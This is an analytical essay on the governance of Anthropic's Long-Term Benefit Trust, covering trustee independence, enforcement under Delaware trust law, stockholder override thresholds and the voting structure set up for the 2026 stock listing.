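Stubbs had dealt with Anthropic's products as a customer. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to leading models, including Claude. His dean announced on 1 October that Stubbs was leaving that post, and less than three weeks later Anthropic announced that he had joined the Trust.

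This is weak evidence against his independence from Anthropic, because Harvard was buying a service and customers are usually free to criticise a supplier. The greater risk is to Harvard, because Stubbs remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, where he may have to discuss the products of a company whose board he helps to elect.

### A trustee who became an executive

Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a job at Anthropic is the hardest test of the Trust's independence so far. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported on 4 August that he was leaving the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for about seven months. He now reports to Daniela Amodei and manages the company's relations with the US government and the other countries where it is expanding.

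Anthropic had an obvious business reason to hire Cuéllar, and might well have wanted him even if he had never been a trustee. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses, and the Trump administration had temporarily barred the company from selling its two best models to foreigners. Cuéllar had worked in the Obama White House, sat on the California Supreme Court and led the Carnegie Endowment until July. He had also co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed.

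It is unclear whether any rule of the Trust restricted the move. The 2023 descriptions contain no waiting period before a trustee may work for Anthropic, and Dastin mentions none. If the trust agreement had one, it was short or could easily be waived, because Cuéllar went straight from one role to the other. He did have to give up his seat, because no employee of Anthropic could be a trustee independent of its management.

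Such waiting periods are common where one person's job is to check another's work. Under American law, for example, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year. The rule is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a client they hope to join.

A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid electing directors who would make trouble for the executives who hand out such jobs. If two candidates for the board looked equally good, he might prefer the one management liked, without being corrupt or even aware of his bias.

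Cuéllar may have discussed a job with Anthropic while he was still a trustee, but Dastin doesn't report when the talks began or whether he withdrew from any of the Trust's business. He was one of three trustees when the Trust elected Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board in April 2026 and, presumably, when it elected Chris Liddell in February. Those two directors now make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, so he helped choose people who oversee his present employer. He was also a trustee for more than two months while Kreps's seat was empty. If the talks began during that time, he should have stayed out of the search for Kreps's successor.

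The move therefore shows only that a trustee can go directly to a senior post at Anthropic, not that he favoured management as a trustee or that anyone offered him the job as a reward. But every later trustee now knows such a move is possible, which weakens Anthropic's claim that its trustees are financially disinterested. Trustees cannot own shares while they serve, but a chief officer of a company about to go public can usually expect to receive a lot of stock.

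Cuéllar is also the only one of the five people who have left the Trust to go to work for Anthropic, and one case is a small sample. Christiano left for a government body that studied the risks of advanced models, which is closer to what one would hope for from a former trustee. But the change in the Trust's membership may make moves like Cuéllar's more likely, because a company in trouble with governments has more use for a former judge with White House experience than for the head of a global health charity such as Evidence Action.

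Whatever the motives, the company left the Trust short-handed by hiring one of its four trustees. The remaining three still had to find a director, replace a colleague and follow the listing.

A waiting period of a year or two before former trustees could work for Anthropic would deal with much of the problem. Some good candidates might decline to serve under that rule, but the Trust looks for people with established careers, and most of them could do without the option of working for one company. A milder rule would require trustees to disclose any job talks with Anthropic at once and to stop voting until the talks ended.

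### What trustees can ask Anthropic for

Trustees have other jobs and see the company from outside, so most of what they know about it has to come from Anthropic. They can't do much to check management if they learn only what management chooses to tell them, so their independence depends on the agreement that lets them request information and resources.

Under the test Morley and colleagues describe, a request must be "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. That would exclude hardly any important safety questions. Trustees could presumably ask for test results on an unreleased model, or for a report on whether a foreign government could steal it.

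The two grounds for refusal that Morley and colleagues mention are examples, so there may be others. The ground based on expense is hard for the company to meet, because the cost must "manifestly" exceed the benefit to the Trust. If the trustees asked for an extra round of safety tests that cost $2 million, Anthropic could not refuse simply because the tests were expensive, and a company that investors had valued at $965 billion would struggle to argue that the cost was manifestly out of proportion.

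The other example, protecting confidential customer information, could cause more trouble. If the trustees wanted to know exactly what the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to permit before the two fell out, the company could treat those requests as confidential because the Pentagon was a customer. Yet a dispute over military uses is the sort of case in which commercial and public interests might conflict. Anthropic could often avoid this problem by removing names or summarising the terms, but it would then be deciding how much the trustees saw.

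If the trustees' right to resources extends to paying outside experts, they could hire AI safety researchers to examine the company's test results. They could then make up for some of the expertise the Trust has lost without waiting for a vacancy or finding a specialist willing to serve.

If Anthropic refused a request, the trustees could turn to the Class T directors. Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, so management would find it hard to deny these directors access. But they owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so they might not be able to share everything they found with the trustees. They could still act on it themselves as board members, and the trustees could consider any reluctance to do so when deciding whether to re-elect them.

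## Who can take the trustees to court

The trust agreement sets rules for what the trustees weigh and whom they consult, but these rules have little force unless someone can sue when the trustees break them. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue, and someone else needs the right to do so.

Charitable trusts have the same gap, so the law usually lets a public official enforce them. According to CALI's textbook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, this can be the state attorney general or another official, while the donor cannot enforce the trust unless its terms allow it. Anthropic's lawyers relied instead on section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, which covers trusts for noncharitable purposes and gives the attorney general no role. Charitable status would probably have been hard to obtain anyway, because the Trust's purpose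 includes Anthropic's pursuit of profit.

### What Delaware law says about enforcers

When Anthropic created the Trust, section 3556 of the Delaware Code, *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), allowed a trust's terms to appoint a person to enforce it. If the terms named nobody, or if the last person named was no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company and trust disputes, could appoint someone. A person with an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest" could ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer.

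That exception shuts out almost everyone the Trust is supposed to help. The Trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, so everybody has an interest in it, but the statute excludes this general kind of interest. A hospital seriously damaged by one of Anthropic's models might claim a closer interest, since the Trust's purpose also covers people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Even if a judge agreed, the hospital could only ask for a new enforcer and could not sue the trustees itself.

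The hospital would face another obstacle, because the court appoints an enforcer only when no remaining enforcer is willing and able to serve. Anthropic could answer that it was still willing to serve but saw no breach.

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote the section in August 2025. It applies to trusts "whenever created", and therefore to Anthropic's. A trust's terms can now take away the right to petition the court, and can give one person or group "exclusive standing", so nobody else may sue. The Trust's agreement could therefore close even the narrow route open to the hospital.

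Another change made enforcers, the people with the right to sue, fiduciaries unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Under that default, an enforcer must use its power to serve the trust's purpose, so an investor could not properly sue Anthropic's trustees just to raise the share price.

### Anthropic and its long-term stockholders

Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic gave the right to enforce the Trust to itself and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of its equity for long enough. They did not specify the percentage or the period. Those figures should be in the trust agreement, which is Exhibit 99.1 to the registration statement, according to the exhibit list described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

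Almost any percentage would be expensive to reach. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, each 1% of Anthropic was worth $15 billion. The holding period is also a barrier, since a hostile investor can't buy a large stake and sue immediately. For example, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock on 20 November 2026. That was less than 0.1% of the company at the same valuation, and the holding period for those shares would only just have begun.

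The description refers to equity, not votes. Anthropic says in its registration statement that its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N stock, which carries the same financial rights as ordinary shares but normally no vote. If the agreement counts equity in the way Morley and colleagues suggest, a large technology company with no vote on most matters could still qualify to sue the trustees. The employees' Class E stock carries some votes but no financial rights, so it might not count at all.

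None of these potential plaintiffs represents the public. A stockholder group could choose to sue for the public's sake, but nobody has the job of doing so. Section 3556 would have let Anthropic appoint a university or an AI safety nonprofit as an additional enforcer.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the list short. The trustees have other jobs, and an enforcer who disliked their choices could sue them each time they elected a director. A high ownership threshold and a long holding period protect them from that. But Anthropic could have limited nuisance suits in other ways, such as letting an outside enforcer sue only over serious breaches.

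### Enforcing the terms and changing them

Stein-Perlman quoted the enforcement clause in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It worried him, though he did not know what it meant. He suspected that it gave Anthropic and its stockholders a second way to disempower the trustees, separate from the stockholder override. He later wrote that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke the rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious.

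The statute supports what he was told. A purpose trust needs an enforcer, and if its terms don't name one, the court can. Other states have similar rules, and according to the official summary of the 2025 bill, reproduced by Plural Policy, the rewrite was meant to bring Delaware into line with modern purpose trust statutes elsewhere. However, the law did not require Anthropic to choose itself and its investors as enforcers. The enforcers it chose include the people whose financial interests the Trust is meant to counterbalance.

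Enforcement and amendment also have different effects. Suppose the trustees elect a new trustee without first consulting the chief executive, as the agreement requires. Anthropic could ask a judge to cancel the election and make them consult him. The trustees could then elect the same person, and their powers would not change. With the override, a large enough majority of stockholders could take away the trustees' power to elect directors even if the trustees had followed every rule, and no judge would need to find a breach.

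Delaware lets the parties to a trust settle disputes or modify its terms out of court, and the 2025 act extends these procedures to trusts without beneficiaries. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update*, a law firm's summary, notes that this saves the time and expense of a judicial proceeding. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, every enforcer serving at the time must consent to such a modification or not object to it. An enforcer can therefore block a modification made this way but cannot make one alone.

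The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) also bars anyone from altering or eliminating a trust's purpose except through the out-of-court procedure or under special rules for cases such as a purpose that has become unlawful. Stockholders might therefore find it easier to strip the trustees of their powers than to give the Trust a new mission, such as maximising profit. A court might still treat an amendment power differently if it was written into the original agreement.

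### Trustees who ignore stockholders

Suppose the trustees decide that stockholders' returns no longer matter and tell every board candidate that they will elect only people who promise to ignore those returns.

This would breach the trustees' own duty. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees, like the directors, must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The trustees may decide how much weight to give profit in a given case, but they must give it some.

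Anthropic could sue the trustees, but a company's board controls its lawsuits, and the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Those directors, called Class T directors, would have to approve a suit against the people who elected them and can remove them. They might approve it, since they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Long-term stockholders would be more dependable plaintiffs because they would not need the board's permission.

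The plaintiffs could ask the Court of Chancery to order the trustees to consider returns, or to cancel an election held on improper terms. Delaware law also lets the court remove a trustee for a breach of trust. Damages would achieve little, because the Trust's single share has no economic rights and the five trustees could not personally cover even a small fall in the value of a trillion-dollar company.

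This case would be unusually easy to prove because the trustees announced what they were doing. If they had considered returns and still preferred cautious directors, they would have been using the discretion the agreement gives them. Judges generally leave such decisions alone unless a trustee acted dishonestly or unreasonably.

Stockholders with enough votes for the override could avoid the trial, so a lawsuit is most useful to a group large enough to enforce the agreement but too small to change it.

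### Trustees who never act

Now suppose that Anthropic's safety staff warn the trustees that the company is about to release a model without properly testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The trustees thank them but request no documents and don't raise the warning with any director. The company releases the model, and the trustees don't replace the directors who approved the release. A year later, the trustees respond to a similar warning in the same way.

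This could be a breach too, because the trustees must use their powers for the mission as well as for profit. The same plaintiffs could sue, but they would have much less reason to. Anthropic's management wanted the release, and most investors probably expected to make money from it. The employees who gave the warning could sue only as part of a stockholder group that met the threshold.

A large, long-term investor that fears a disaster would ruin the company can usually get a meeting with the chief executive, which is quicker and cheaper than suing the trustees.

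A dissenting trustee might also be able to sue. General trust law usually lets one trustee sue another over a breach, although an exclusive standing clause might prevent this. The dissenter would be suing the colleagues who decide each year whether to renew the dissenter's term.

Anyone who did sue would have trouble proving the breach. Outsiders would probably never hear of the warning, and trustees who do nothing leave few records of their reasons. The trustees could also plausibly argue that the release was a matter for the board and that they still had confidence in the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy.

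If the plaintiffs won anyway, a judge might order the trustees to examine the test results, or remove those who had refused to, but would be far less likely to tell the trustees which directors to dismiss. The model could have been on sale for months by then, so the ruling would mainly help prevent future failures.

The enforcement clause therefore protects investors from overzealous trustees much better than it protects the public from passive ones. An outside enforcer with a right to see the trustees' records would reduce this imbalance. The enforcer would still struggle to overturn the trustees' judgement, but the trustees would have to expect questions about how they had responded to warnings.

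### Suing the directors instead

An investor who objected to the release could instead sue the directors who approved it over their balancing duty. Since the listing, an investor has needed only $2 million of stock to do this. That is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price, which Zinner reports as $83. A wealthy donor or an AI safety nonprofit could afford that, whereas even 1% of the company would cost thousands of times as much.

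Stockholders need to hold the $2 million in stock only on the day the suit begins. But a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision. A nonprofit that wanted to be able to challenge a future release would therefore have to buy shares before the directors decided on it.

Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a suit involving MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation whose two largest lenders gained control of it through a financing deal. Stockholders alleged that the board committee that evaluated the deal had breached its duties, though they accepted that the committee was independent and disinterested. In July 2026 the court dismissed the suit for good because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough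 to overcome the law's protection for directors who make informed, disinterested balancing decisions. It also held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest price when they sell it.

The MPower dispute was about a change of control, and a judge might look at a dangerous product differently. But the same protection would apply to Anthropic's directors if they had read the safety staff's warning, had no conflict of interest and approved the release for reasons a sensible person could accept. They would be more exposed to liability if they had refused to read the warning, because the law protects only informed decisions. The threat of a suit gives directors a reason to look at the evidence before a release, even if it rarely changes what they decide.

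## How stockholders could amend the Trust under the 2023 terms

A court can only hold trustees and directors to the existing rules. Changing the rules requires an amendment, and the 2023 terms allowed three ways to make one. As Morley and colleagues described them:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree on the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree on it. This was possible only until the Trust could elect a majority of the board.
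- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, whether or not the trustees agree.

The term "stockholder override" refers only to a supermajority of stockholders amending the Trust without the trustees. The 2023 amendment procedures covered changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights, so smaller corrections may have been easier to make.

### Amendments the trustees support

If the trustees had wanted to serve two-year terms in the summer of 2024, they could have changed the trust agreement with the directors' agreement and without asking stockholders. From November 2024, when the Trust became entitled to elect a majority of the board, they would have needed the stockholders' agreement instead. Morley and colleagues don't explain the cut-off, but the obvious reason is that without it, the trustees could have filled most of the board and then asked the directors they had chosen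 to approve whatever new powers they wanted.

Even before the cut-off, trustees and directors could not have amended the certificate by themselves. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must declare an amendment advisable and the stockholders must then approve it. The exceptions are minor, such as a change of company name.

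The November 2024 date comes from TIME, which interviewed Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, in May 2024 and reviewed the incorporation documents. TIME reported that the company had already passed the fundraising milestones, and that the Trust would be entitled to two of the five board seats that July and three that November. This fits the certificate's eight-month wait after the $6 billion target, because Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment in March 2024, eight months before November. The Trust could therefore have elected a majority of the board about seventeen months before its appointees made up a majority.

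### The thresholds

In 2023 Anthropic wrote only that the override needed "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman published the numbers in June 2024 in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The software developer Willison (2026) found that Stein-Perlman had also shared his copies of the certificate from 2021 to 2024, so others can check his reading.

Before Anthropic could change the certificate's terms on Class T stock, a stockholder vote had to reach the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could do this either by winning three separate votes, among the founders, the Series A investors and the other investors with voting preferred stock, or by winning a single overall vote of all the stock "entitled to vote generally".

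| Test | Whose votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Overall vote | All stock entitled to vote generally | At least 75% | At least 85% |

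The thresholds rose in November 2025, one year after the Trust's power finished phasing in (the "one-year anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date"). During that year, the Trust was entitled to a majority of the board but had only the weaker protection.

For the Series A investors, the threshold fell slightly in November 2025, from a majority to "at least" half. This may be loose drafting, but it meant that a group holding exactly half of that stock could approve a change on the Series A investors' behalf. Previously, such a group could only block a change by withholding its votes.

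Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic's public description referred to this clause, it was "odd and misleading". He did not elaborate, but the description differs from the clause in two ways. Until November 2025, the clause required only a bare majority of each of three groups, which most people would not call a supermajority. Anthropic had also written that the thresholds would increase as the Trust's power phased in, but this clause raised them only once, a year after the phase-in ended. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement, which was then private.

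All of these percentages are of the stock outstanding, not of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Many small stockholders don't vote, which makes 85% of the outstanding votes harder to reach than 85% of the votes cast.

Stockholders could not avoid the thresholds by lowering them first, because under Delaware law a company can alter a supermajority clause in its certificate only by the same supermajority. Anthropic's certificate also required the approval of at least 75% of the board to change the Class T terms or the amendment clause itself.

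### The directors' part

Under the 75% rule, the Class T directors could block an amendment by voting together once there were enough of them. On a board of five, an amendment needed four votes. If the Trust had elected three of the five directors, at least two of those three would have had to support the change. On a board of seven with four Class T directors, an amendment would have needed six votes, including at least three from Class T directors.

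The rule gave the Trust much less protection while the Trust was slow to fill its seats. Jay Kreps was the only Class T director from May 2024 to May 2025, and one of the board's five seats was empty. Assuming the other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, as they were in the summer of 2025, those three made up exactly 75% of the directors in office. They could have approved an amendment over Kreps's objection if the rule counted only directors in office, but not if it also counted the empty seat.

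A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Class T stock after the Trust had elected its three directors. Stockholders could not have amended the certificate without the board, because Delaware law requires the board to propose the amendment. To act alone, they would have needed to use the trust agreement.

### Shares without votes

The overall vote excluded non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock. Excluding Class T meant that the Trust's shares did not count against Anthropic's stockholders when they tried to reach 85%. Excluding the non-voting preferred stock mattered more because of who held it.

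By 2024 Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic, and TIME raised the possibility that they could force a change to the Trust. Israel said they could not, because neither company owned voting shares and so neither would count towards the supermajority. He said the same of the holders of Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed.

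The certificate supports part of Israel's answer, since it excludes non-voting preferred stock. It doesn't list who owns that stock, so the rest of his answer depends on his word as the company's lawyer. His account is plausible and matches Anthropic's 2026 registration statement, in which its strategic business partners still mostly held stock without a general vote.

The exclusion also meant that Amazon and Google could not vote against an override, even if they thought the Trust made Anthropic a safer partner.

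Non-voting stock also made every voting share count for more, so ownership stakes alone don't show who could have changed the Trust. A source told TIME that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of the company. If each owned 14% and other non-voting investors owned 10%, only the remaining 62% of the company would have carried votes. Voting stockholders who together owned about 53% of the company could then have reached the 85% threshold, and one who owned a little over 9% could have blocked them.

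### A worked example

The table below uses an imaginary company with 100 votes. The founders have 20, staff with ordinary voting shares have 20, the Series A investors have 12, and investors with other voting preferred stock have 48. Stein-Perlman tried to work out Anthropic's real figures from public information but couldn't, partly because some Series C shares carried votes and others didn't.

| Who votes for the change | Votes for | Until November 2025: separate votes | Until November 2025: 75% overall | From November 2025: separate votes | From November 2025: 85% overall |
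|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the staff | 80 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Everyone except the founders | 80 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 15 founder votes, 7 Series A, 36 other preferred | 58 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 11 founder votes, 7 Series A, 25 other preferred | 43 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Everyone except founders with 6 votes | 94 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
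| Everyone except the staff and a Series A investor with 7 votes | 73 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A change needs only one "Pass" for the period in which stockholders vote on it. At 85%, any bloc with more than 15 votes can defeat the overall vote, so the staff can defeat it alone. But the staff have no part in the separate votes. When everyone else supports the change, it falls short of 85% in the overall vote but passes through the separate votes, because the founders and both groups of investors are unanimous.

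In this example, the separate votes can succeed from November 2025 with 58 of the 100 votes, if the right stockholders cast them. Before then, 43 would have been enough, even if the holders of the other 57 had all voted no. Stein-Perlman called the threshold before November 2025 "pretty low", and on these numbers he was right.

The founders gained most from the increase. Everyone else could previously outvote them with 80 votes, but after the increase the founders' 20 votes were enough to make an amendment fail both tests. A minority of the founders cannot always make it fail both. If founders with 6 of those 20 votes object, the amendment fails the separate votes because only 70% of the founders' stock supports it, but it passes the overall vote with 94 votes.

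To stop an override after November 2025, opponents needed more than 15% of all the votes. They also needed at least one of the following: more than a quarter of the founders' stock, more than half of the Series A stock, or more than a quarter of the other voting preferred stock. A later investor with 16 of the 48 other preferred votes could stop an override alone. The staff would need an ally, and an investor with 7 votes would be enough if those were most of the Series A votes.

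### Founders and early investors

This design gave Anthropic's founders more influence than their shareholdings suggest. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), which cites The Information. He and his co-founders had no extra votes per share before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

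In the founders' separate vote, though, each founder's share of the votes depended only on how much they owned compared with the other founders. Anthropic has seven co-founders. If all seven counted as founders and held equal amounts of voting stock, four could have carried that vote until November 2025. After that, it would have taken six, so any two could have defeated it. A founder with 2% of the company would have had a seventh of the votes in that group. New funding rounds would have diluted their share of the company but not their share of the founders' vote.

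The certificate leaves the definition of "Founders" to the Voting Agreement, which was private. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a founder who left Anthropic would still count as one, or what would happen to the stock if a founder gave it to a foundation.

The Series A investors also kept voting power out of proportion to their investment. They put in $124 million in 2021, according to a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, which lists Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among them. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on catastrophic risks from AI for years. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, so less than a thousandth of the money came from the Series A. Yet holders of most of the Series A stock could defeat the separate votes, however much stock the later investors owned.

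This may have been the best protection for the Trust in the separate votes, because some of the people with a veto had invested partly out of concern about AI risk. It depended on those investors keeping their stock, and it did not prevent an amendment by an 85% overall vote.

Fortune (2026) called the power of a supermajority of investors to end the arrangement a "kill switch". But under the thresholds Stein-Perlman published, outside investors could have acted without the founders only if they had enough stock to win the overall vote. After looking further into who held the shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that the threshold was "super reasonable", though he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

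### The Trust's own vote on changes to the certificate

Reaching the threshold might not have been enough to change the certificate. Delaware law gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights", even if the certificate doesn't provide for that vote. The Trust was the only holder of Class T stock, so it could have vetoed an amendment that harmed that class.

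Excluding Class T stock from the 85% calculation doesn't remove this veto. The calculation only measures whether the other stockholders have reached their threshold, and the holder of the affected stock uses a separate class vote to accept or reject the loss.

Whether the veto applies depends on what counts as a class's powers. The Delaware Supreme Court addressed this question in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Chief Justice Seitz, 2024). Fox and Snap had amended their certificates to protect their officers from paying damages for carelessness. Holders of non-voting stock sued because they had not been given a class vote, arguing that the amendments took away their power to sue. The court ruled against them, holding that the law protects the powers a certificate gives to a particular class, including those that Delaware's default rules add, but not the rights that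 come with owning stock in general.

The Trust would have had a much better case than the Fox and Snap stockholders. Electing certain directors is the main purpose of Class T stock, the certificate states the power expressly, and no other class shares it. A simple repeal of that power would almost certainly have needed the Trust's vote. Amy Simmerman, one of the lawyers who designed the Trust, represented Fox in the case, so the drafters are unlikely to have overlooked the rule.

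An amendment that weakened the Trust less directly might have avoided the class vote. Seitz relied on a 1942 case, *Dickey Clay*, in which a company authorised more of one class of stock, so that more shares ranked ahead of its common stock for dividends. The common stockholders had no right to a class vote, because the amendment worsened their position relative to other holders without changing the special rights of their own shares.

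Suppose a certificate lets the Trust elect three of five directors, and the company then adds four seats for other stockholders to fill. The Trust can still elect three directors, but they are no longer a majority. Under the reasoning in *Dickey Clay*, a judge might find that this change required no class vote. Stein-Perlman at first thought the clause on board seats in Anthropic's certificate had a loophole of this kind, but he concluded that another clause closed it.

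Mergers are another possible gap. Delaware's courts have held that a merger can eliminate a class's rights without a separate vote of that class, unless the certificate provides otherwise. The board would first have to approve the merger, so a board majority elected by the Class T stock could block it.

### How an override could bind the Class T stock

The Trust's veto seems incompatible with a stockholder override. If the trustees could veto any change to the Class T stock, stockholders could not change it without them. Stein-Perlman saw a similar conflict in the certificate. As he read it, the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not disempower the Trust while the stock existed. He said this reading "seems crazy", because another part of the certificate set out the vote for changing those terms.

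The two documents fit together if the override works through the trust agreement. The veto belongs to the Trust as the owner of the stock, but the trust agreement determines who acts for the Trust. If stockholders can change that agreement without the trustees, they can change who uses the veto. An override could then proceed as follows:

1. A supermajority of stockholders amends the trust agreement without the trustees' consent. The amendment replaces the trustees, or obliges the Trust to vote its Class T stock as the stockholders wish.
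2. The Trust, now under different control, removes the Class T directors and elects new ones.
3. If the stockholders also want to abolish the Class T stock, the new board proposes an amendment to the certificate.
4. The stockholders approve it by the required threshold, and the Trust casts its class vote in favour.

Stockholders who wanted only a more cooperative board could stop after the second step. Because they would not have changed the certificate, neither the class vote nor the 75% board rule would apply. The Class T stock would still carry the right to elect a majority of the directors, but the stockholders would have decided who voted it.

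The order of the amendments also matters, because stockholders who changed the trust agreement first could replace the people able to block a change to the certificate. Changing the certificate first would require the support of several Class T directors and then the Trust's own vote. This is why Stein-Perlman thought the 75% rule would give the Trust "tons of protection" against changes to the certificate but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

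The Trust's purpose would still bind the new trustees, but the stockholders able to sue them for ignoring it would often be the ones who had just installed them.

Amending the trust agreement would have been an easy way to weaken the Trust, so the agreement's amendment thresholds were at least as important as the certificate's. A lower threshold in the agreement would have made the certificate's protections almost useless. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate and the main agreements between the Trust and the company all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments. If so, the 75% and 85% thresholds and the separate votes probably applied to the trust agreement too.

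### The September 2026 certificate

loops read the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. It did have a way to convert Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but this required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. In other words, it let the trustees and stockholders end the arrangement together, and neither could do it alone. The need for stockholder approval is also a safeguard against trustees who fall under management's influence, since they could not simply give the Trust's power away.

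loops inferred from this that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust without its consent "must live in the LTBT itself", using an abbreviation for the Trust, and presumed that the trust agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve it.

This conflicts with TIME's 2024 report, which attributed the override to Anthropic's incorporation documents. Anthropic may have removed a clause since then. A simpler explanation is that the certificate TIME reviewed contained the Transfer Approval Threshold, which requires an 85% vote before a change can happen. That is easy to mistake for an override, under which an 85% vote would be enough by itself.

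Anthropic could have put a true override in the certificate, under which the Class T stock would lose its votes automatically once enough stockholders voted for that. Delaware law allows a certificate to make a class's powers depend on outside events. No amendment would have been necessary, so the Trust would have had no class vote on the change. The conversion clause that loops describes is different because it needs the Trust's consent.

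His conclusion also fits Stein-Perlman's reading of the earlier certificate, under which only the Trust could end the Class T stock. The word "must" is the weak point in his argument, because the Trust also seemed to be a party to the private Voting Agreement, which could have contained some of the override's terms. Nineteen days after loops wrote, Anthropic filed the trust agreement along with the registration statement for a listing. That listing changed whose votes an override needs.

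## How the 2026 stock market listing changed who can alter the Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed and that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. As loops had expected, the company replaced the certificate he had read with a new one for the listing. The new certificate gave seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most questions put to stockholders.

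Existing stockholders had to agree to this. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked them to approve a special class of shares for Dario Amodei and six others. (Palantir is a data analysis company whose founders also hold stock with a variable number of votes.)

The Trust probably could not have blocked the founders' shares with its own vote. The shares left its right to elect directors unchanged, and under the Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning in the Fox and Snap case, a class of stock votes separately only on changes to its own special powers. The Class T directors had a better chance of blocking the shares, because the board must propose such an amendment and they held three of its six filled seats. A tie would have defeated the proposal, since Amodei stood to gain from it and could hardly have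 used his casting vote. At least one Class T director therefore presumably accepted the founders' majority.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a claim on its profits. The table combines descriptions from Anthropic's registration statement and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

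| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| F (one share) | The Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
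| T (one share) | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few listed matters | None |

The Class F share's votes rise in proportion to those of the Class A stockholders. If the Class A stockholders have a total of 499 votes, the Class F share carries 501, and if Anthropic issues enough new stock to double their votes to 998, it carries 1,002. As Popular AI points out, selling more shares to the public therefore does not reduce the founders' majority.

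Zinner, drawing on the final prospectus, describes a seven-member board on which the general vote elects three directors and the Trust elects four. The founders alone can fill all three general seats. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

The founders' voting power no longer depends on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and together these shares make up roughly 9% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F share. Founders of listed technology companies often have extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because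 the founders' majority does not extend to most of the board.

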